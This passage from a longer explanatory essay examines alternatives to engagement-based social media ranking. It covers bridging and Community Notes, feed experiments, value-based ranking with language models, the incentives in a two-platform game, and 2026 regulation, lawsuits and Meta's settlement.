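| Feeble joke | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 1.00 |

A ranking by total approval puts the attack first. If the score is the lower of the two numbers, the flood report wins easily. If the score is the balance between them, the joke wins, although hardly anyone liked it. All bridging rules penalise the attack, but they can put different posts in its place.

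The best-known use of bridging is in Community Notes, formerly Birdwatch, which adds corrections written by volunteers to posts on X. Other volunteers rate each note, and the algorithm fits a model to their ratings:

predicted rating = average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

The positions lie on whatever axis best explains the disagreements between raters, so nobody has to label anyone as left-wing or right-wing. If one camp likes a note and the other dislikes it, the last term accounts for the split and the note's helpfulness score stays low. Only a note that both camps like gets a high score, and X displays it on the post if the score is high enough.

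In 2022 Twitter's researchers found that people rated notes chosen this way as more helpful, and that the notes were better at correcting false beliefs. However, a false claim may never get a note if raters split completely over it. The method also chooses notes, not the posts in a feed. *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect* (2024) describes bridging as having had "varying success" at X and at Polis, a tool for public consultations.

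An internal Facebook study from 2020 found that comments that appealed to a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality, with more helpful and respectful language, than those that appealed to one side.

A creator who wants to game a bridging score has to win over people who do not normally agree, which is harder than exciting their own supporters. Someone could still run fake accounts that vote with the other camp for a while and then approve the post they want to promote. Creators could also write bland posts, or attack a group that both camps dislike. Even without gaming, a bridging feed could bury important news that one side does not yet want to hear, such as the first reports of a scandal in its own party.

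### Bridging and the accuracy of beliefs

The experiment on beliefs that the Max Planck Institute for Human Development summarised in 2026 compared bridging with four other rankings. *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, gives detailed results. Readers saw three short posts on each of six topics. Three topics were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity, and three were forecasts, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record.

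The bridging feed showed the posts with the most even balance of liberal and conservative upvotes. An "intelligence-based" feed showed people posts that the other side had upvoted and their own side had passed over, in the hope that these contained inconvenient facts. The personalised engagement feed showed the posts that people's own side had upvoted most. The unpersonalised engagement feed added up everyone's upvotes and downvotes. A fifth group saw random posts.

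The researchers repeatedly drew groups of 100 participants from each condition and compared them. In the table, 50% would mean no difference.

| Compared with | Chance that bridging led to more consensus | Chance that the intelligence-based feed made the group's average more accurate | Chance that it made individuals more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised engagement | 65% | 60% | 72% |
| Unpersonalised engagement | 38% | 17% | 25% |
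| Random posts | 35% | 67% | 80% |
| Bridging | – | 57% | 59% |
| Intelligence-based | 33% | – | – |

Bridging performed better than the personalised engagement feed but worse than every other method, including choosing posts at random. This may be partly because bridging ranks posts by balance, which can select posts that few people on either side found persuasive.

The unpersonalised engagement feed did best on accuracy, even though readers found it the least civil and most emotional of the five. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* reports that the intelligence-based feed improved accuracy compared with engagement-based ranking, but in the 2024 figures this holds only for personalised engagement ranking. The experiment is therefore better evidence against showing people what their own side likes than against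 ranking by engagement in general.

Even that conclusion is tentative. The percentages describe these participants and do not establish statistical significance. Accuracy also depended on how three events turned out, so a ranking would have scored worse if its feed led people to a reasonable forecast that happened to be wrong.

### Five rankings on real feeds

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the six-month experiment on Facebook, Reddit and X, tested bridging under more realistic conditions. Stray and colleagues chose three of the five rankings through a competition. They added two that used software from Jigsaw, a unit of Google that helped pay for them. Each ranking went to between 1,312 and 1,444 people, and another 2,729 kept their normal feeds.

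| Ranking | What it did | Effect on affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, moral outrage and attacks on groups | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | Not significant |
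| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 reliable and politically varied sources, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 SD |

Of the five rankings, Diverse Approval is the closest to the bridging used in Community Notes, except that a language model guessed what each party would like instead of counting real votes. Its effect was not statistically significant, which is disappointing for supporters of bridging but not decisive, because all five estimates pointed towards less polarisation and the experiment was too small to separate the rankings reliably. The version that moved down toxic posts had the clearer result, but the experiment was also too small to show that doing so is essential.

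On average, the new rankings reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and increased it by 0.32 on X. Diverse Approval, the exception, reduced time on X and had no significant effect on Facebook or Reddit. The average increase on X is only about 19 seconds a day, but it suggests that X had not found the ranking that kept these people longest, so a company could make its feed calmer without losing active time.

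People's experiences got slightly worse, by 0.038 SD on an index of four questions. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes caused most of the decline. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news and surprising opinions can be unpleasant, and that these rankings may have removed posts that people valued. Add News also didn't measurably increase people's knowledge of the news. Not everyone would count people's cooler feelings towards their own party as an improvement.

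Generalised social trust rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. But the researchers tested ten main outcomes as well as secondary ones, which is a reason for some caution about results that only just pass the usual threshold for statistical significance. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, and people probably saw many posts on their phones in the usual order. The measured effects would therefore be smaller than those of changing the order on every device.

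### Letting a language model read the posts

A record of clicks and replies shows that people reacted to a post but not what the post contained. A language model can distinguish a sympathetic reply from an insulting one, and can assess a new post before anyone has reacted to it. Piccardi and colleagues used a language model to find hostile posts. A platform could also use one to rank posts by what each user says they care about.

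*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh et al., 2025) describes a way for people to build feeds from their own values. GPT-4o rates each post from 0 to 6 on the 19 values in Schwartz's theory. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1. Each rating is multiplied by the weight for that value, and the post's score is the sum of the results.

Suppose someone sets caring to 1, achievement to 0.5 and power to −1. A post about a colleague's award for charity work, rated 4 for both caring and achievement, scores 6. A post gloating over an election victory, rated 3 for achievement and 5 for power, scores −3.5. Even hundreds of angry replies to the gloating post would not affect its score.

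GPT-4o's ratings are about as good as a person's. On 4,562 posts that several people had labelled, its ratings were on average 0.95 points from the consensus, compared with 1.07 for an individual human rater. When 141 participants saw their usual feed beside one ranked by a value important to them, they correctly identified the re-ranked feed 76.1% of the time. They always recognised a feed about protecting nature, but did no better than chance with one about not upsetting other people. Feeds that combined several values were also harder to recognise.

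The new order was almost uncorrelated with X's (average correlation 0.06). However, the method only reordered posts that X had already selected for the user's "For You" feed, so predicted engagement still determined which posts were available.

Nobody has published a long test of how much such feeds reduce engagement. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite early research in which ranking posts with anti-democratic attitudes lower did not measurably reduce it, but that is a much smaller change than re-ranking a whole feed. The platform would also have to pay to run a language model on every post.

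People may not know which of 19 abstract values they want more of. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) mentions a tool with 78 dimensions, including wisdom and usefulness, which offers more choice but takes more effort to use. Another approach is to interview people about what they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), feeds built from such interviews agreed with 61% of participants' choices between pairs of posts. Feeds that people specified by hand agreed with 51% and the baseline feed with 48%, both close to the 50% expected by chance.

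Giving people exactly what they ask for could create the value echo chamber that Epstein warned about. A person who values tradition might never see a good argument for change, and a person who values equality might never see a good argument against a particular welfare programme. A platform could combine this method with bridging by reserving part of the feed for posts that appeal to people with different values.

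The other danger is that somebody else will choose the values. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that a platform or government could use the same tool to impose values on a population. This could happen without sinister intent, because many people keep the default settings. When Meta let users hide like counts, 0.72% did, but when it hid them by default, 35% left them hidden. Whoever chooses a feed's default values would therefore probably choose them for many of its users. The language model also introduces bias, since earlier research has found that such models lean towards Western and left-wing views.

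Engagement-based ranking also favours some values over others, so keeping it doesn't avoid the problem. But if a company writes down a weight of 0.5 for tradition, people can see and dispute that choice, so executives may prefer to put weights on replies instead.

Language models may be easy for creators to game. An author can open an attack on immigrants with a few lines about caring for children, and the model may rate the post highly for caring. Creators can also rate their drafts with a similar model, revise them, and post only the one that scores highest. El and Zou's experiments suggest that software could quickly learn to do this for them.

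### What makes a signal hard to exploit

In Milli's model, the effort creators put into a signal is proportional to its weight divided by the difficulty of faking it. Tests of a new signal are therefore usually too optimistic, because they measure how well it tracks value before creators have a reason to fake it. For example, diverse approval correlated with quality in Facebook's comments, but the commenters were not trying to win diverse approval.

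The most useful protection against gaming is to choose signals that are easiest to raise by benefiting the user. A clickbait headline that attracts clicks takes a minute to write, but people are unlikely to return to a saved recipe months later unless it is good. The delay gives them time to find out whether the recipe works, but it also makes the signal slow and sparse, so the platform needs far more data before it can give the signal much weight.

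A ranking signal is safer if creators cannot choose whose opinion counts. Random surveys have this advantage over likes, and bridging has it to some extent, since a creator's fans cannot supply the approval of the other side. A signal is also harder to exploit if creators cannot test it in private. A creator can test a thousand drafts on a language model in an afternoon, but finding out what randomly chosen viewers think requires showing them the post.

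Using several signals with different weaknesses makes it harder to fake all of them at once. A platform can also keep one measure out of the ranking and use it to check the rest. Meta had a measure like this, a survey that asked people whether they had encountered bullying, misinformation and other problems in the past week. If predicted satisfaction rises while more people report bullying, the company has reason to suspect that creators have learned to exploit the prediction.

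Such a check can fail in the same way if the company also uses it to set team goals. Survey answers depend so much on wording that employees can improve a result without deceiving anyone. Workshop participants told Cunningham and colleagues that platforms can try different wordings until they find an innocuous question whose answers justify a controversial change.

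## Who sets the objective and what could change their reasons

Some alternatives to engagement-based ranking made feeds calmer with little drop in use, and companies have known about several of them for years. A company may still keep an objective it knows is flawed because advertisers pay it for attention, it judges its staff partly by usage, and its rivals may gain any attention it gives up.

### Who bears the cost of a calmer feed

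In *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, Edelson compares feeds to cars because the safest design of either is not always the most profitable. If people scroll less, a platform shows fewer ads that day, but many of the benefits come later or go to someone else, such as a teenager who sleeps better or a politician who receives less abuse.

Staff face a similar problem. A team that has promised to raise daily use within six months will have to explain any fix that lowers it. The benefits may appear after the team's results are due, or in another team's figures, such as the number of complaints. This can happen even if everyone wants a better feed. At Facebook, a proposed fix for the spread of false content had to avoid materially reducing "meaningful social interactions", the measure the company had set itself.

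### A game between two platforms

Suppose platforms A and B compete for the same users, and each chooses either a provocative feed or a calm one. If both are provocative, each earns 100. A platform that turns calm alone loses 10, of which 6 goes to its rival and 4 disappears because people put down their phones. If both turn calm, nobody has a reason to switch, so each loses only 4. A calm feed also earns its owner a benefit, b, because users stay loyal for longer and advertisers pay more. The table shows the earnings if b is 7. (All the numbers are invented.)

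| | B is provocative | B is calm |
|---|---|---|
| **A is provocative** | A earns 100, B earns 100 | A earns 106, B earns 97 |
| **A is calm** | A earns 97, B earns 106 | A earns 103, B earns 103 |

A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns 3 more by being provocative, whatever the other does, so both choose provocation and earn 100, although each would earn 103 if both were calm.

If b is below 4, both companies lose money even if they switch together, so they will oppose a rule that binds them equally. If b is between 4 and 10, both would gain from such a rule, but neither will switch alone. If b is above 10, each company gains by switching to a calm feed whatever its rival does, so neither needs a rule to protect it from the other.

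Real companies play this game repeatedly, so each could hold back for fear that the other will retaliate. But most platforms keep their weights private, which makes it hard to notice when a rival has become more provocative. An explicit agreement between competitors might also break competition law.

### What happened when researchers hid toxic posts

The best field evidence on this trade-off comes from *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 742 people, mostly through ads on Twitter, to install a browser extension that recorded their use of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for two weeks. For the next six weeks, the extension also hid toxic text from a randomly chosen group, who weren't told when this began. The researchers counted text as toxic if their software predicted that at least about three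 in ten people would call it toxic. The extension hid 7% of the posts, comments and replies that the group would otherwise have seen.

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Average toxicity of the text people saw | −73% |
| Time on Facebook | −1.3 minutes a day (−9.2%) |
| Ads seen on Facebook | −2.3 a day (−27%) |
| Ads seen on Twitter | −0.5 a day (−6%) |
| Time on 38 related websites | +1.8 minutes a day (+22%) |
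| Toxicity of what participants wrote on Facebook | −30% |
| Toxicity of what participants wrote on Twitter | −25% |

Facebook would have to charge 37% more per ad to make up for a 27% fall in the number of ads. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues put the lost revenue at $440 across all participants over the six weeks, or about 60 cents each, which would add up to a large sum for a platform with hundreds of millions of users.

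The extra time on other websites went mainly to social media such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing. This corresponds to the 6 that moves to the rival in the game. The study doesn't show what share of the lost attention moved, but the gain elsewhere was larger than the loss on Facebook alone. Participants' comments were also less toxic, which benefits other people more than the platform that loses the attention.

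In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, an increase of 18%. The researchers also asked how much money people would need to read similar posts again, and found some evidence that they wanted more for a hateful post than for a neutral one. There was no such difference for a post with swearing, which people found more entertaining than the clean version. Both kinds of post increased clicks, but only the hateful one seems to have made people worse off.

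The field experiment probably overstates what a careful company would lose. The extension deleted posts without replacing them, whereas a platform could fill the gaps with other posts people like. The alternative rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, for instance, barely changed how long people spent on each platform. The participants were also heavy desktop users, so the percentages may not apply to people who scroll on a phone.

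*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports an experiment on an Indian platform similar to TikTok that replaced some users' personalised ranking with randomly chosen posts. Those users shared fewer toxic posts, mostly because they viewed fewer posts of any kind, and less because they became choosier about what to share. Where this is true, a company cannot reduce the harm without also reducing use.

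### Does the market already reward better feeds?

Companies can reply that b is large when measured beyond the first few weeks, as the long tests of quality scores at YouTube and Facebook suggest. If those results are typical, competition will eventually push platforms towards better feeds.

This argument works well for spam and clickbait, which people soon tire of, but less well for posts that people find gripping and later regret. In Kleinberg's model of the two selves, users leave only when the feed gives them no net benefit, so the threat of losing them deters a platform from offering the worst feeds but doesn't push it to offer the best one. People may also put up with a bad feed because their friends are on the platform.

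Advertisers could punish a platform directly, since few want their ads shown beside abuse. Many complained after Musk bought Twitter in 2022. According to price data cited by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, the average price of a thousand ad views on the platform fell from about $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, then rose to $2.23 in 2024. The pressure on prices seems to have been brief, although an average price does not account for the ads that companies stopped buying.

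### Letting users choose

In 2026, 46% of Americans said they preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones, according to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*. Among the heaviest users, 44% preferred algorithmic feeds and 38% chronological ones. These users may spend so much time on social media because they enjoy ranked feeds, or they may have come to like what they see most often.

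The difference matters commercially because a company that sells ads earns money based on the total time people spend on its product, rather than how many people use it. Someone who scrolls for four hours a day sees about as many ads as eight people who scroll for half an hour each. A ranked feed can therefore be more profitable even if most users would rather not have it.

Feed preferences also vary with age. An earlier poll, described in YouGov's *Democrats twice as likely as Republicans to say misinformation on social media*, found that adults under 30 preferred algorithmic feeds by 51% to 30%, while older adults preferred chronological ones by 57% to 16%. In March 2023, only 38% of the younger group had preferred algorithmic feeds. Laws that restrict ranked feeds for minors may take away something many of them like, which counts against such laws only if one trusts that preference.

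Poll answers are also a poor guide to which setting people use. X makes the choice unusually easy by putting its two feeds side by side. Of the 4,965 people in the 2023 experiment on X's ranking, 24% had been using the chronological feed. They were volunteers, so this is only a rough guide to uptake, but it is well below 46%. Where an option is harder to find, most people probably keep the default, as they did when Meta let users hide like counts.

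A choice between two feeds may also leave out the one people would like best. Some researchers therefore favour "middleware", where outside organisations rank a platform's posts while users keep their accounts and friends. Bluesky already works this way. People there enjoyed the calmer feed that Brady's team built, but the researchers had assigned it to them, so the result doesn't show how many would have looked for one themselves.

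Middleware has two further problems on a platform like Facebook. An outside organisation running a feed would need access to posts by a user's friends, who may never have agreed to share them with it. The organisation would also need income, and if that came from advertising, it would have the same reason as Facebook to hold people's attention.

### The European Union's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act puts its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year they must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including risks to elections, children and people's mental well-being, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. This includes assessing their recommender systems and, if necessary, changing them. They must also offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of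 personal data to predict what someone will like. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. For Meta, which had revenue of $201 billion in 2025, the maximum would be about $12 billion.

The first case to end concerned TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching and liking videos with points they could exchange for vouchers. TikTok withdrew the reward scheme from the EU, and in August 2024 the Commission made the withdrawal binding. In February 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok's main app also broke the law, because of its infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommender system. It said TikTok might have to change the basic design of the service. This finding is not a ruling, and TikTok can contest it. The Commission is also investigating X's recommender system, and in January 2026 widened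 that inquiry to cover X's move to a ranking based on Grok.

The duty to offer a feed without profiling is simpler to enforce. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta, and in October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered the company to make this option easy to find in the Netherlands and to stop switching people back to the profiled feed when they reopened the app. Meta can still keep the profiled feed as the default.

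### American state laws on feeds for minors

In 2024 New York passed a law that forbids platforms from giving under-18s an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. An addictive feed is roughly one that selects posts using data about the user. The law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finalises the detailed rules. California passed a similar law the same year. In September 2025 a federal appeals court upheld most of California's law, including the restriction on personalised feeds, but blocked a provision on showing minors how many likes a post has.

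Federal judges have struck down some other laws that restricted algorithmic feeds for young users or required a parent's permission to join a platform, as the polling firm Change Research (2026) notes. The courts' main concern is the First Amendment, which protects free speech from government restriction.

In 2024 the US Supreme Court wrote that a platform engages in protected expression when it selects posts according to its own standards. It left open whether the same applies to a feed that responds only to how users behave. If such feeds have less protection, a feed ranked only by engagement would be easier to regulate than one that also promotes reliable news. Companies could then defend a ranking in court by adding a few editorial rules to it, and feeds such as Facebook's already contain many such rules.

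### The 2026 trials

American plaintiffs have long struggled to get past Section 230, a 1996 law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. In the cases tried in 2026, plaintiffs avoided it by challenging the design of the apps instead of their content.

| Case | Outcome | Later developments |
|---|---|---|
| One young woman against Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles | $6 million in damages, 25 March | Judge upheld the verdict in June; both companies appealed in July |
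| New Mexico against Meta | $375 million in penalties in March; $567 million and new limits for minors, 6 August | Meta is challenging both |
| States against Meta, Oakland | Settlement of up to $17.1 billion, 26 August | Judge approved it |
| A second trial in Los Angeles, against Meta and Snap | Jury selection began on 28 October | – |

In the first case, the jury found that both companies had negligently designed their services in ways that encouraged addictive use and contributed substantially to the plaintiff's mental health problems. It assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to Google, YouTube's owner, according to the Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026). Half of the $6 million compensated the plaintiff and half punished the companies. A judge rejected the companies' bid to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's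 *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), and both companies have appealed, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

Meta's share was $4.2 million, a negligible amount for a company of its size. But Fortune's *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* (2026) points out that thousands of similar claims are pending, and 5,000 such verdicts would cost Meta $21 billion. BNN Bloomberg's *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media’s harms* (2026) describes the start of the next trial.

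In New Mexico, Judge Bryan Biedscheid compared Meta's platforms to factories and the harm to children to the factories' pollution. He ordered warnings and a limit of 90 hours a month for under-18s, according to Huamani and Schuettler's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). But he refused to make Meta redesign its recommendation algorithms, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* (2026). The judgment, as quoted in rawveg's *Meta Pays 567 Million Dollars* (2026), grants "no abatement relief relative to the design and implementation of Meta's algorithms".

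A time limit can still weaken the incentive to optimise for engagement, because Meta earns nothing from making its feed more gripping for a teenager who has used up the month's hours. But 90 hours a month is about three hours a day, so the incentive is unchanged for anyone who uses the apps less than that.

### A settlement that depends on rivals

JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that Meta's settlement covers 47 states and that Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Ortutay's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that the company agreed to a daily time limit for teenagers, nighttime restrictions, and no push notifications during school hours on weekdays.

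Teenagers will also be able to switch to a chronological feed without personalisation, and Meta will hide like counts from them by default. If defaults matter as much as they did in Meta's earlier test, hiding like counts will affect far more teenagers than offering the chronological feed. Fortune lists curbs on infinite scroll among the settlement's terms, but Jennifer King of Stanford, quoted in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), said the settlement did not address it.

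About $12 billion of the money is guaranteed. Meta owes the other $5 billion or so only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept equivalent restrictions and comparable payments, through settlements, new laws or voluntary compliance. Meta would then also tighten its own limits on teenagers' time. The condition can lapse if a new app attracts at least 5 million teenagers who spend 30 minutes a day on it for four months.

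These terms closely resemble the two-platform game, in which a company earns 97 if it alone must calm its feed and 103 if its rival must do the same. Within hours of the settlement, Meta published a letter urging YouTube and TikTok to adopt the same measures. The reason, according to a statement quoted by Scientific American, was that "when teens are restricted on one app, they simply move to another". That is a sensible concern about teenagers' safety, but a company would also say it if it wanted its competitors to bear the same costs. The letter took little effort to write, though, and doesn't prove that Meta would willingly pay another $5 billion to have its competitors bound by the same terms.

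### Disclosure and long tests

Courts and legislators have mostly changed what surrounds the ranking, such as time limits and notifications. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), written by a group of researchers and industry and policy experts, deals with the objective itself. It asks platforms to optimise for what people value over the long term, using surveys and stated preferences as well as engagement. Its proposals for platforms and lawmakers fall under three headings:

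- **disclosure** of the data and weights in the ranking, of how the company measures long-term value, and of the measures by which it judges the teams that build the feed;
- **choices and defaults**, including at least one feed designed for long-term value, which minors would get automatically;
- **long-term tests**, in which the company keeps some users away from design changes for a year or more, compares them with everyone else and publishes the results, with independent auditors checking the work.

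Publishing the teams' targets may be the most useful of these ideas, and outsiders have rarely discussed it. Unlike X's published weights, the targets would show why the company keeps a change.

The long tests would help with the problem of delayed benefits. If the law required every company to publish a twelve-month result, a manager could no longer count a gain that reverses after three months as a success. The long tests would still miss changes in what creators make, as shorter tests on some of the users do. A company could also pass by testing only harmless changes, unless the law defined which changes it had to test.

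### Objections to outside control

The free-speech objection is stronger against some of these measures than others. A law that told platforms to demote hostile political posts would require the government to decide which posts are hostile. That power would be dangerous whichever party held it, and a government could cite a vague risk to "civic discourse" to press platforms to remove criticism. A law that requires a company to offer a second feed or publish its test results leaves these judgements to users and the company, although American companies have also challenged disclosure laws as compelled speech.

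Procedural rules still require value judgements. Someone has to decide whether a twelve-month test should measure sleep, knowledge of the news, hostility between parties or satisfaction, and a feed may improve one while worsening another. The company already makes these choices in private. Requiring several measures and publishing them all would at least let people debate the results.

The most practical objection is that enforcement is weak. New Mexico's limits apply only in that state and have no deadline. The state won two sums totalling $942 million, less than a day and a half of Meta's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. KANW (2026) reported that its attorney general, Raúl Torrez, called the August judgment historic but complained that decades-old laws still limit what his office can do. In the Oakland case, the four states on trial had been seeking roughly $200 billion, according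 to AEI's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, and the guaranteed part of the settlement equals about three weeks of Meta's 2025 revenue.

The settlement gives an independent auditor access to Meta's raw data and internal documents. Meta must draw up a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Parents would then have to rely on the states' judgement, and outside researchers could not use the data to check whether the new limits had worked.
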